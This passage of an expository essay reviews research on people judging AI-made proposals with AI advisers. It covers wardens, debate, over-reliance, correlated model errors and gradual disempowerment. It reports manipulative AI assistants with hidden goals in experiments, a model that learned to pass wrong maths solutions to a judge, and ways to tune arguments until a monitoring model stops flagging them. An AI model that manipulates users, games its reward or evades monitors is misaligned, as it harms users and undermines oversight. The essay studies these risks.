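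Concentrated influence also gives companies a reason to please the adviser, much as pandering agents please a veto holder. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that many companies changed their pay plans before the first compulsory votes in 2011, apparently to avoid a negative recommendation. Share prices reacted negatively, which suggests that investors thought the changes made the companies worse. But an adviser's pressure can also be useful. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* reports that companies talked to shareholders more when ISS reviewed that contact, and that shareholders seemed to value this.

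Brian Daly, a senior official at the SEC, blames part of the advisers' power on his own agency. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), he explains that fund managers came to believe they had to vote on everything, and that the SEC's past guidance led them to treat an adviser's recommendation as legal protection. Such a fund manager may care more about having a recommendation than about whether it is right. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026), the Justice Department also withdrew a 1987 letter in August 2026 that had cleared ISS's business. The department cited concerns about concentration but didn't accuse ISS of breaking the law.

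Some large investors have begun to rely on the advisers less. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, decided to stop using them in the United States, as reported in Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan believed it was the first large investment firm to drop outside advisers entirely, according to Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*

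Other investors have moved less far. Sugue (2026) reports in *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts* that a group of more than 60 followed the standard recommendations of ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, less closely in the 2025–26 season. The figures don't show how many were using AI. Glass Lewis merged with an AI company in September 2026, so investors who stay with it may end up with AI analysis too.

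If large investors do their own analysis, they are less likely to all make the same mistake, unless their AI systems tend to err on the same cases. But in-house analysis can bring back the conflicts of interest that originally led fund managers to hand some votes to proxy advisers. JPMorgan's bank, for example, sells services to many of the companies whose pay plans its fund managers vote on.

### Choosing, paying and rechecking a checker

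The proposer shouldn't choose the checker if anyone else can. A lottery works well when many people can do the job, as in Gujarat, but it doesn't help when only a few people understand the proposal. In that case, the veto holder can at least insist on approving the checkers and hearing from them directly instead of through their managers.

A veto holder can learn a lot from the price of a check even if she understands nothing else about it. Many of Gujarat's audits were priced too low to cover the laboratory tests, so anyone who knew what the tests cost could have worked out that the audits were incomplete. Paying the checker herself removes one conflict of interest, but she also has to want a good answer. Investors who only want to show that they took advice will probably buy the cheapest advice available.

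Like random inspections of proposals, rechecks don't need to be frequent if the consequences of exposure are severe enough. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and an inspector repeats one reading in five, there is about an 89% chance that the inspector will repeat at least one of the falsified readings. Rechecking requires something definite to recheck, which a board rarely has when it considers a merger.

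The penalty for an error also has to come soon enough to influence the checker. Andersen lost its whole business over Enron, but in February 2001 that loss was a remote possibility and the fees were much more immediate. In Gujarat, the most an auditor could lose under the bonus scheme was $350 per audit, yet reports seem to have become more accurate as soon as the scheme began. The people who repeat the readings need checking too, so the veto holder can pick a few of their readings at random and pay somebody else to take them again.

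## What happens when people use AI advisers to judge AI advice

JPMorgan's fund managers now get voting advice from an AI system. Other people who have to judge a proposal without an expert they trust can also ask an AI system for advice. But proposers can use AI to argue their case too, so an AI adviser has to be able to counter those arguments.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and expert humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted opinion by about 8 points more than a chat about something else did. AI shifted it by almost 5 points more than that, although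 the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

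Five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That does little to help a veto holder who has to sign a contract the same day.

### A second AI system that warns the user

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested one defence, a second AI system that reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it suspects manipulation. They call it a warden. It can't block anything, and the user is free to ignore it. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and 120 people each worked through four tasks with an AI assistant:

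- **Hiring.** The participant compares two candidates for a job with an AI consultant.
- **File access.** A coding agent helps the participant set up a website and asks for permission to use files on the computer.
- **Board pitch.** The participant chooses between a bold and a safe business strategy to present at a board meeting.
- **Investment.** An AI broker discusses three simulated funds with a participant who wants the highest return.

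In two of the four tasks, chosen at random, the assistant was an adversary with a hidden goal. Depending on the task, it pushed the weaker candidate, asked for access to the user's entire home folder, argued for the bold strategy even though it might pay less based on the data, or promoted a worse fund that earned the broker a high fee. In the other two, the assistant was honest.

Without a warden, participants made the adversary's target decision 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time, even though the warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was a weaker model than the adversary (Gemini 3 Flash). Some participants might have made the wrong choice without any pressure, so 65.4% probably overstates how many people the adversary persuaded, but this doesn't affect the 35-point drop.

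The warden cut the adversary's success by 45 points in the investment task, 39 in file access and 38 in the board pitch, but only 19 in hiring. Wachowiak and colleagues say little about why. One likely reason is that the warden could point to specific problems in the other tasks. It could tell an investor to stick to her calculation of the expected return, or tell a website owner that the project didn't need her whole home folder. In the board pitch, it could quote the adversary's appeals to guilt. But any honest discussion of two job candidates raises doubts about both, so manipulation is harder to recognise in hiring. The warden's false alarms fit this explanation, because it often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates for manipulation.

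The gap could also be due to chance. Each task had only about 60 conversations with an adversary, split between people with and without a warden, and the 19-point drop isn't statistically significant.

The warden also made people follow good advice 8.6 points less often. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest broker's interest in expected returns as manipulation. But in the file task, users who became wary of an honest agent usually offered it specific files instead of a folder, which was arguably safer.

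Whether this is a good trade depends on how common adversaries are. In the experiment, they made up half of the assistants. If a bad decision and a missed good one are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only if at least one assistant in five is an adversary. If a bad decision is ten times as harmful as a missed good one, the threshold falls to three in 100.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which an AI system took the user's place. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. The weak warden therefore gave most of the protection that the stronger one did. Warnings with an explanation worked much better than a bare statement that there was a risk. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these figures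 are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how people will behave.

### Debate and consultancy

A warden advises in private, whereas in *debate* two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues alone. They typically assign the consultant to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

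In early experiments, the debaters could often read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate, and that many human judges erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Also in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found that debate helped AI judges much less when they could see everything the debaters could. An opponent who can quote from the proposer's files may therefore help a veto holder more than one who has read only what she has.

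Later experiments have tested people with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. Consultancy left average accuracy at about 60%, but its effect depended on which side the consultant argued. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood.

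Consultancy looks bad in these experiments partly because the consultant is wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 80% of the time, they would reach about 75% accuracy, which is better than they did with debate. But a biased proposer is most likely to mislead the veto holder when he has the most to gain, and she can't tell from his average record which cases those are.

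In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while people given a consultant ended at about 50%. The people who read debates had started out less accurate, and each group had fewer than 100 members, so the final gap of nine points could easily be chance. Groups reached 65% when they voted and gave more weight to confident members. Discussing the question together after the debate did not improve accuracy.

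Debate had mixed results for AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. These judges probably knew most of the answers already, so they had less to learn from debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation of when debate helps. AI judges decided whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem was correct, with or without a critic's comments. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when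 it had a critique to read. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions to maths problems were correct. When the model argued alone, it soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the same model was also trained as a critic to attack the solutions. With the critic, the model's accuracy on the problems peaked at about 75% instead of 73%, and held up as training continued.

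This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early runs, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting it to at most 150 words stopped this, but also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limiting the AI's length and speed likewise removed its advantage over the coached debaters. A veto holder could set such limits for both proposers and advisers, and ask for more detail where she needs it.

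### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

An adviser's average effect can hide *over-reliance*, which means following the adviser when it is wrong. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know the right answers and compare people with and without help, separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared people with an AI fact-checker at judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on about 88% of the 1,918 sentences and the average person on about 75%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so it made sense to give those to people.

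Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups different kinds of AI help with the hard sentences, while a tenth worked alone. Only showing people search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing AI arguments had neither effect, perhaps because they ignored both. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority view of people who had seen only the evidence was 91.3% accurate, better than the AI or people alone.

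*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of questions, including science problems, long texts and conversations in which someone might be lying. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, got 69% right, while a majority vote of people got 50%. People were right and the AI wrong in only 9% of cases, so choosing perfectly between them could have added at most 9 points. The best method in the study added 0.4 points.

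For the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. The table shows how the gain depended on whether the AI was right, and includes the results from the other two studies.

| Help from the AI | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
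|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for one answer (Rahman and colleagues) | +22 points | −23 points |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +15 points | Significantly worse |
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |

Xu and colleagues interpret their result as over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study because people improved less where the AI was wrong, rather than getting worse. People did tend to fixate on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

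Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with long texts but not with detecting deception. When asked to break down a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the speaker had a hidden motive. The AI's confidence also didn't indicate whether it was right about deception, so people couldn't use it to decide when to step in.

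### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The best results come from a task in which people could quickly check the AI's work. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can issue a default judgment, which lets the lender or debt buyer collect without a trial. Court staff are supposed to verify the paperwork first. In Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case, and because the defendant hasn't responded, they are often the only people looking for mistakes.

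Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 92 requests for default judgments from companies that buy debts. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

The team then built an assistant that assesses whether each legal requirement is met and links to the passage in the file that supports its answer. They trained 66 law students to review such cases and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Students with the assistant judged about 5 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took a quarter less time. The gains were largest when students had to find the answer in a long file. For the date of the last payment, which determines whether the claim is too old, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%.

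Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students working alone judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from its correct recommendations. On most requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though this difference may be due to chance.

There is less evidence on the most serious errors, because only 11 of the reviews involved a defect that should have ruled out a judgment. Students working alone caught eight of these, and students with the assistant caught nine. The assistant helped more with claims that asked for too much money, raising the number caught from 11 to 17 out of 18.

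The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that court staff don't normally use, and those without the assistant still caught most of the serious defects. A checklist and more time might therefore help the court even without AI. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court, which should show whether staff keep checking the quotations after hundreds of cases.

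AI advisers can become less useful as people get better at a task. Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking experiment with the same pool of people, who had improved with practice. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than if they had worked alone.

### Advisers with goals of their own

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI advisers and set their goals. The researchers told the warden to protect the user, but the adversary's published instructions didn't mention a warden, so the adversary had no particular reason to disguise its pressure. A proposer who knew that the veto holder used a warden could test his arguments on the same model until it stopped flagging them.

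None of the studies tested a warden with a hidden goal. Such a warden might steer users more easily than an openly self-interested broker, because users think the warden is on their side. Participants rated their trust in the honest warden at 3.9 out of 5. As a side effect, the honest warden also discouraged some participants from taking good advice, and a company that wanted to block a rival's proposals could design its warden to do this.

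An adviser can also learn a bad goal in training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for convincing the judge, and before they limited how much it could write, it learned to win by writing more. A company that trains its adviser to please customers could similarly end up with one whose warnings sound convincing whether or not anything is wrong. The proposer's AI and the veto holder's might also miss the same errors, especially if both come from one company, as the adversary and the warden did in the experiment with people.

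### Decisions whose outcome nobody learns

The experiments on wardens, debate and assisted checking all scored decisions against answers the researchers already knew. Many proposals have no such answer. For example, a board that turns down a merger never learns what the merger would have been worth, and when AI models judged research proposals, the only standard available was what human experts preferred.

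A veto holder who doesn't have the right answers can't tell how often she is wrong to follow her AI adviser. If she agrees with it 95% of the time, she may be trusting it too much, or it may be right that often. She also can't tell when its help has started to make her judgments worse. This happened to the practised fact-checkers, and Jain and colleagues noticed only because they had the correct answers.

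A veto holder could test her AI adviser on old proposals whose results are known, without telling it the results. This might work for a court or a lender with thousands of similar cases. It is harder for a board judging mergers, which are rare and differ a great deal. Past mergers may also appear in a recent AI model's training data, in which case it could identify the ones that failed without being any good at judging a new one.

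## Whether an AI adviser removes dependence or moves it

A person who can't judge a contract can hire a lawyer to judge it for her. She still knows little about contract law, but if the lawyer is capable and loyal, the other side gains little from knowing more than she does. Some researchers expect AI advisers to do the same for people who have to approve proposals from AI systems. Others think these people would only shift their dependence to the adviser and the company that makes it.

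### Loyal advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change society, argues for the first view in an interview with 80,000 Hours. One of his examples is from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the main US public health agency kept others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. The president could have overruled the agency but couldn't easily tell whether its objections were sound. Shulman thinks a trustworthy AI adviser could have told the president which objections to overrule and how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election. The president could also have cited the advice if the decision turned out badly.

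The president would have to trust this adviser more than he trusts the agency. Shulman answers that powerful people can have their allies or subordinates build an AI system, or at least audit one. That helps a president much more than a patient, who can't commission an audit. He also recognises the problem of an adviser whose maker has a stake in the decision. If someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that favours OpenAI, they have good reason to doubt the advice. Shulman expects some people to choose advisers that confirm what they already believe, but his best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world.

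### Losing control while keeping the veto

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers can punish them, and partly because they need people to do the work. As AI takes over more of the work and thinking, both reasons weaken.

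A veto can lose its value in the same way. Suppose a town council has approved AI-written budgets for ten years, and nobody on its staff can write one any more. The council can still refuse a budget, but then the town has none, so the council, like the roof owner with a very bad status quo, will accept almost anything. Even if a loyal adviser pointed out every fault in the budget, the council would still have to approve it.

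Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that everyone has an AI representative loyal to them personally, and concludes that this would help only at the margin. One of his reasons is that states and corporations have goals too, and if they can afford far more AI than an individual can, they may outmatch her adviser. In the experiments with AI wardens, a warden weaker than the adversary gave most of the protection that an equally capable one did. This is some evidence against Kulveit's argument, although the adversaries in those experiments weren't trying to get past a warden.

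*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the 2025 paper, points out that people are often selfish and incompetent. It argues that AI that reliably pursued the goals people intended could handle many problems better than they do, so handing decisions to it might increase people's effective control. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

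Time is less useful if people have no alternative to AI. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get work done, people who want to take the work back have to find someone else to do it. The argument also depends on how fast AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people would have longer to learn where their advisers fail.

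### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Even a perfectly loyal adviser is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the proposer. Suppose each of them misses a flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their mistakes are correlated, both miss it more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If one misses a flaw with probability *p*, the other with probability *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, both miss it with probability

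*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With *p* and *q* at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between their errors | Both miss the flaw | Share of the proposer's missed flaws that the adviser catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most to the veto holder. The proposer has presumably removed any flaws they noticed before she sees the proposal, so the adviser is useful only for catching the flaws the proposer missed. At a correlation of 0.5, an adviser that catches 90% of all flaws catches fewer than half of these.

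She may therefore do better with a less accurate adviser whose errors are less correlated with the proposer's. If an adviser misses 5% of flaws and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the proposer's, 3.8% of flaws get past both. If it misses 10% but the correlation is 0.25, 3.25% do.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A more capable pair can still be safer. If the proposer and the adviser each missed only 2% of flaws and the correlation rose to 0.7, both would miss a flaw 1.4% of the time instead of 5.5%. But the adviser would catch only 29% of the flaws the proposer missed, so most of the improvement would come from the proposer.

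### How often AI systems err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6.

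The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were worth only about two votes on another test, which had fixed right answers.

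Choosing an adviser from a different company helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's experiment, models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

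The formula shows why the benefit is small. When each model misses 10% of flaws, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate by only 0.9 percentage points. The joint miss rate varied much more between pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A veto holder therefore learns more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

Even a different kind of AI may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and another type of AI judge make correlated errors, though its data can't separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the people who set the right answers.

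### Programs and code reviews

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had people independently write 27 programs to the same specification, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average, and the average fell to 131 when three programs voted.

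Voting among three programs was a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have gone wrong less than once in a million inputs. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 problems. According to Ghanem, voting among five programs gave less than half the gain that independent failures would have brought.

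Zietsman (2026) studied AI code review, where one AI system checks code written by another. Claude always found all five textbook mistakes planted in code it had written. AI reviewers from several companies did worse on mistakes that only someone who knew the industry's rules would recognise. One program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five attempts, but the other three reviewers never did, and Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as correct. None of the four reviewers caught a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes in any of the 20 attempts.

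Tests written from the rules caught every mistake, but Zietsman knew where the mistakes were when he wrote the tests. His experiments were also very small, and he presents them as directional evidence. Still, the diagnosis rule illustrates why more AI reviewers may not help. If the rule isn't in the code and no reviewer knows it, the reviewers have nothing to compare the code with.

### Advisers that favour their own kind

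*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written which. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

A model may favor its own answers because it makes the same judgments when rating answers as when writing them. If it recommends a certain drug, it will probably also rate answers that recommend that drug highly. So a veto holder who uses the same model as the proposer can't tell whether the model's approval reflects the quality of the proposal or a mistake that both copies make. Removing the author's name won't help much, because revealing the names in this experiment slightly weakened the preference.

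The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older models, with no model judging its own answers. An answer got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Much of this difference was associated with how predictable the wording was to the judge. The judges weren't very reliable, though, and reversed their choice more than half the time when the two answers swapped places.

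Not every study finds such a preference. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored cybersecurity plans, and putting a model's own name on a plan made no difference on average. That experiment changed only the labels, so it couldn't detect a preference for familiar content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) is a more serious challenge because it finds that models share a preference for AI-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, switching to another company's adviser won't remove the bias, and a proposal written by a person may be at a disadvantage whichever AI system reviews it.

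### Human experts share errors too

It would be unfair to reject AI advisers because they aren't independent, since human advisers aren't either. Two surgeons who trained at the same hospital may overlook the same complication, and Knight and Leveson's human programmers made the same mistakes on the same hard parts of the task.

Ghanem accepts this but says what matters is whether the adviser shares the proposer's blind spots. He expects a human reviewer to share fewer of an AI proposer's blind spots than another AI would, because people learn in different ways from different material. This is plausible, but he presents it as something to measure. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people on the sentence task would be worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But he assumes the people are interchangeable, which leaves out mistakes that people with the same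 training have in common.

An independent reviewer also has to be good at the task. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the AI adviser caught 45% of the flaws the proposer had missed. To do as well, a person whose mistakes were independent of the proposer's would have to catch at least 45% of flaws on her own, which she couldn't do on many technical proposals.

The veto holder can also lose her independence by reading the AI's verdict before forming her own. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. He recommends that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

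### Who checks the adviser?

If the veto holder needs an adviser to check the proposer, she may need a second adviser to check the first, and so on. If the first adviser is much easier to check than the proposer, the chain can usefully stop there.

One way to reduce the veto holder's dependence on an AI adviser is to give it a narrower task. Finding a clause in the contract that contradicts the summary is much easier than judging whether a company should buy a rival, and the veto holder can read the clause herself. For some tasks, she can use a tool that isn't a language model, such as a program that checks code for memory errors. Ghanem points out that such tools don't share the AI's blind spots but can only check what somebody has specified.

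She can also test the adviser on known cases. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which it misses the proposer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would mean the adviser was independent. With a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example, the rates are 55% and 10%, so the ratio is 5.5. He recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, recalculating it whenever either side changes its model, and keeping the test cases secret so that nobody can train for them.

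The test can include only flaws that somebody eventually found. If the proposer, the adviser and everyone else miss the same flaw, it never becomes a test case, so the measured ratio is probably too low.

When nobody knows the right answers, the veto holder can at least look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues describe asking two models separately about a statement and its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and she can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. A board could similarly ask in separate conversations whether a merger would raise profits and whether it would fail to, but this test won't catch an adviser whose wrong answers don't contradict each other.

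The veto holder can also check an adviser by comparing it with rivals. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63% when at least one disagreed. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that a question needed a closer look, although agreement was far weaker evidence than it seemed.

For some questions, such as whether a scientific paper is important, nobody can know the right answer when the decision is made. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in such cases, a reviewer who criticises a paper shouldn't also be able to turn the criticism into a recommendation to reject it. It suggests that someone else should first check whether the evidence supports the criticism, and that the paper's authors should be able to challenge it. A veto holder could similarly ask her AI adviser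 for objections and evidence instead of a verdict, and let the proposer reply. This limits the damage from a bad adviser, but she still has to decide which side is right.

Finally, she can replace the adviser. The threat to do so is credible only if she has an alternative, as Christiano's point about taking work back suggests. A patient can ask another AI system the same question in a minute. A bank may need many months to switch if its adviser has had access to its records for years and runs through custom software.

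### One company on both sides

The same company may supply both the proposer and the adviser, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and its automated check. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so getting the adviser from a second company may do little to reduce shared errors.

A second supplier is more useful against a conflict of interest. Suppose a company's AI drafts a city's rules on data storage, and the same company's AI advises the city on whether to approve them. If both favour terms that keep the city as a customer, their agreement is no evidence that those terms are good for the city. A rival company's AI would have no reason to hide the problem, though it might exaggerate it to win the contract. But on some questions all the suppliers have the same interest. If three AI companies' systems all recommend regulating AI companies leniently, their agreement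 should give a legislature little reassurance.

A single supplier can also change both systems at once. An update might give the proposer and the adviser the same new weakness, which tests of the adviser from before the update wouldn't reveal. Ghanem adds that someone who tampers with the data used to train both systems could corrupt both.

### Losing the ability to disagree

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." A person who spends her days approving an AI agent's work gets less practice doing it herself, so she becomes worse at recognising mistakes, while the mistakes that remain are rare and difficult. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 for people who supervised automated machinery.

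Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what would happen if companies trained AI agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could lead agents to produce more of them, which would make careful review even harder.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and someone has to follow what it is doing. The reply is partly convincing, but much of their evidence on AI comes from early studies and users' own reports, so it is too soon to say how much skill people will lose or how fast.

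People can lose a skill without losing control. Few people can still do long division quickly, but this gives calculator makers no power over them, because a faulty calculator would soon disagree with the others. Patients never had a surgeon's skill, so this kind of loss doesn't affect them. The loss is most serious for people such as judges and engineers, whose own judgement is the main check on the proposer.

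Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers should regularly do some of the work without AI, and that employers should plant known errors in the AI's output. A reviewer who misses too many would get a break or more training. They acknowledge that this testing is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the records to rate their staff. Unaided work is also slower, so a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop it.

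### Would she notice, and could she act?

An AI adviser has restored a veto holder's judgement if she would notice an error in its advice on the next important proposal and could do something about it. Otherwise, she has only moved her dependence from the proposer to the adviser.

She can test the first part by having someone replace the adviser's reports on a few old proposals with wrong ones. The errors should be of the kinds that both the proposer and the adviser make, since obvious errors would make her seem better at catching mistakes than she is. She can test the second part by working without the adviser for a week, or with a different one, and seeing which decisions stall.

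By this standard, the assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles mostly restored judgement. The law students who used it caught most of its mistakes, and a reviewer who found a serious defect could recommend refusing the request. A typical Claude Code user can stop the agent whenever she likes, but most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so she probably won't notice when the automated check has let one through. The town council with no one left to write a budget, by contrast, may know exactly what is wrong with the proposal and still have to approve it.

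A client often wouldn't notice bad advice from her lawyer. But other lawyers and judges may notice it, she can hire someone else, and a professional body can punish the lawyer. Other people can also catch an AI adviser's bad advice, if they are independent of the AI's maker and warn the user in time for her to refuse the proposal.

Moving dependence can still be an improvement. A patient who can't judge either her surgeon or her AI adviser may be better off relying on the adviser if the surgeon earns a fee for each operation and the adviser's maker earns nothing from operations. She should worry if the maker starts taking a commission from the hospital, because the advice could change without her being able to tell.
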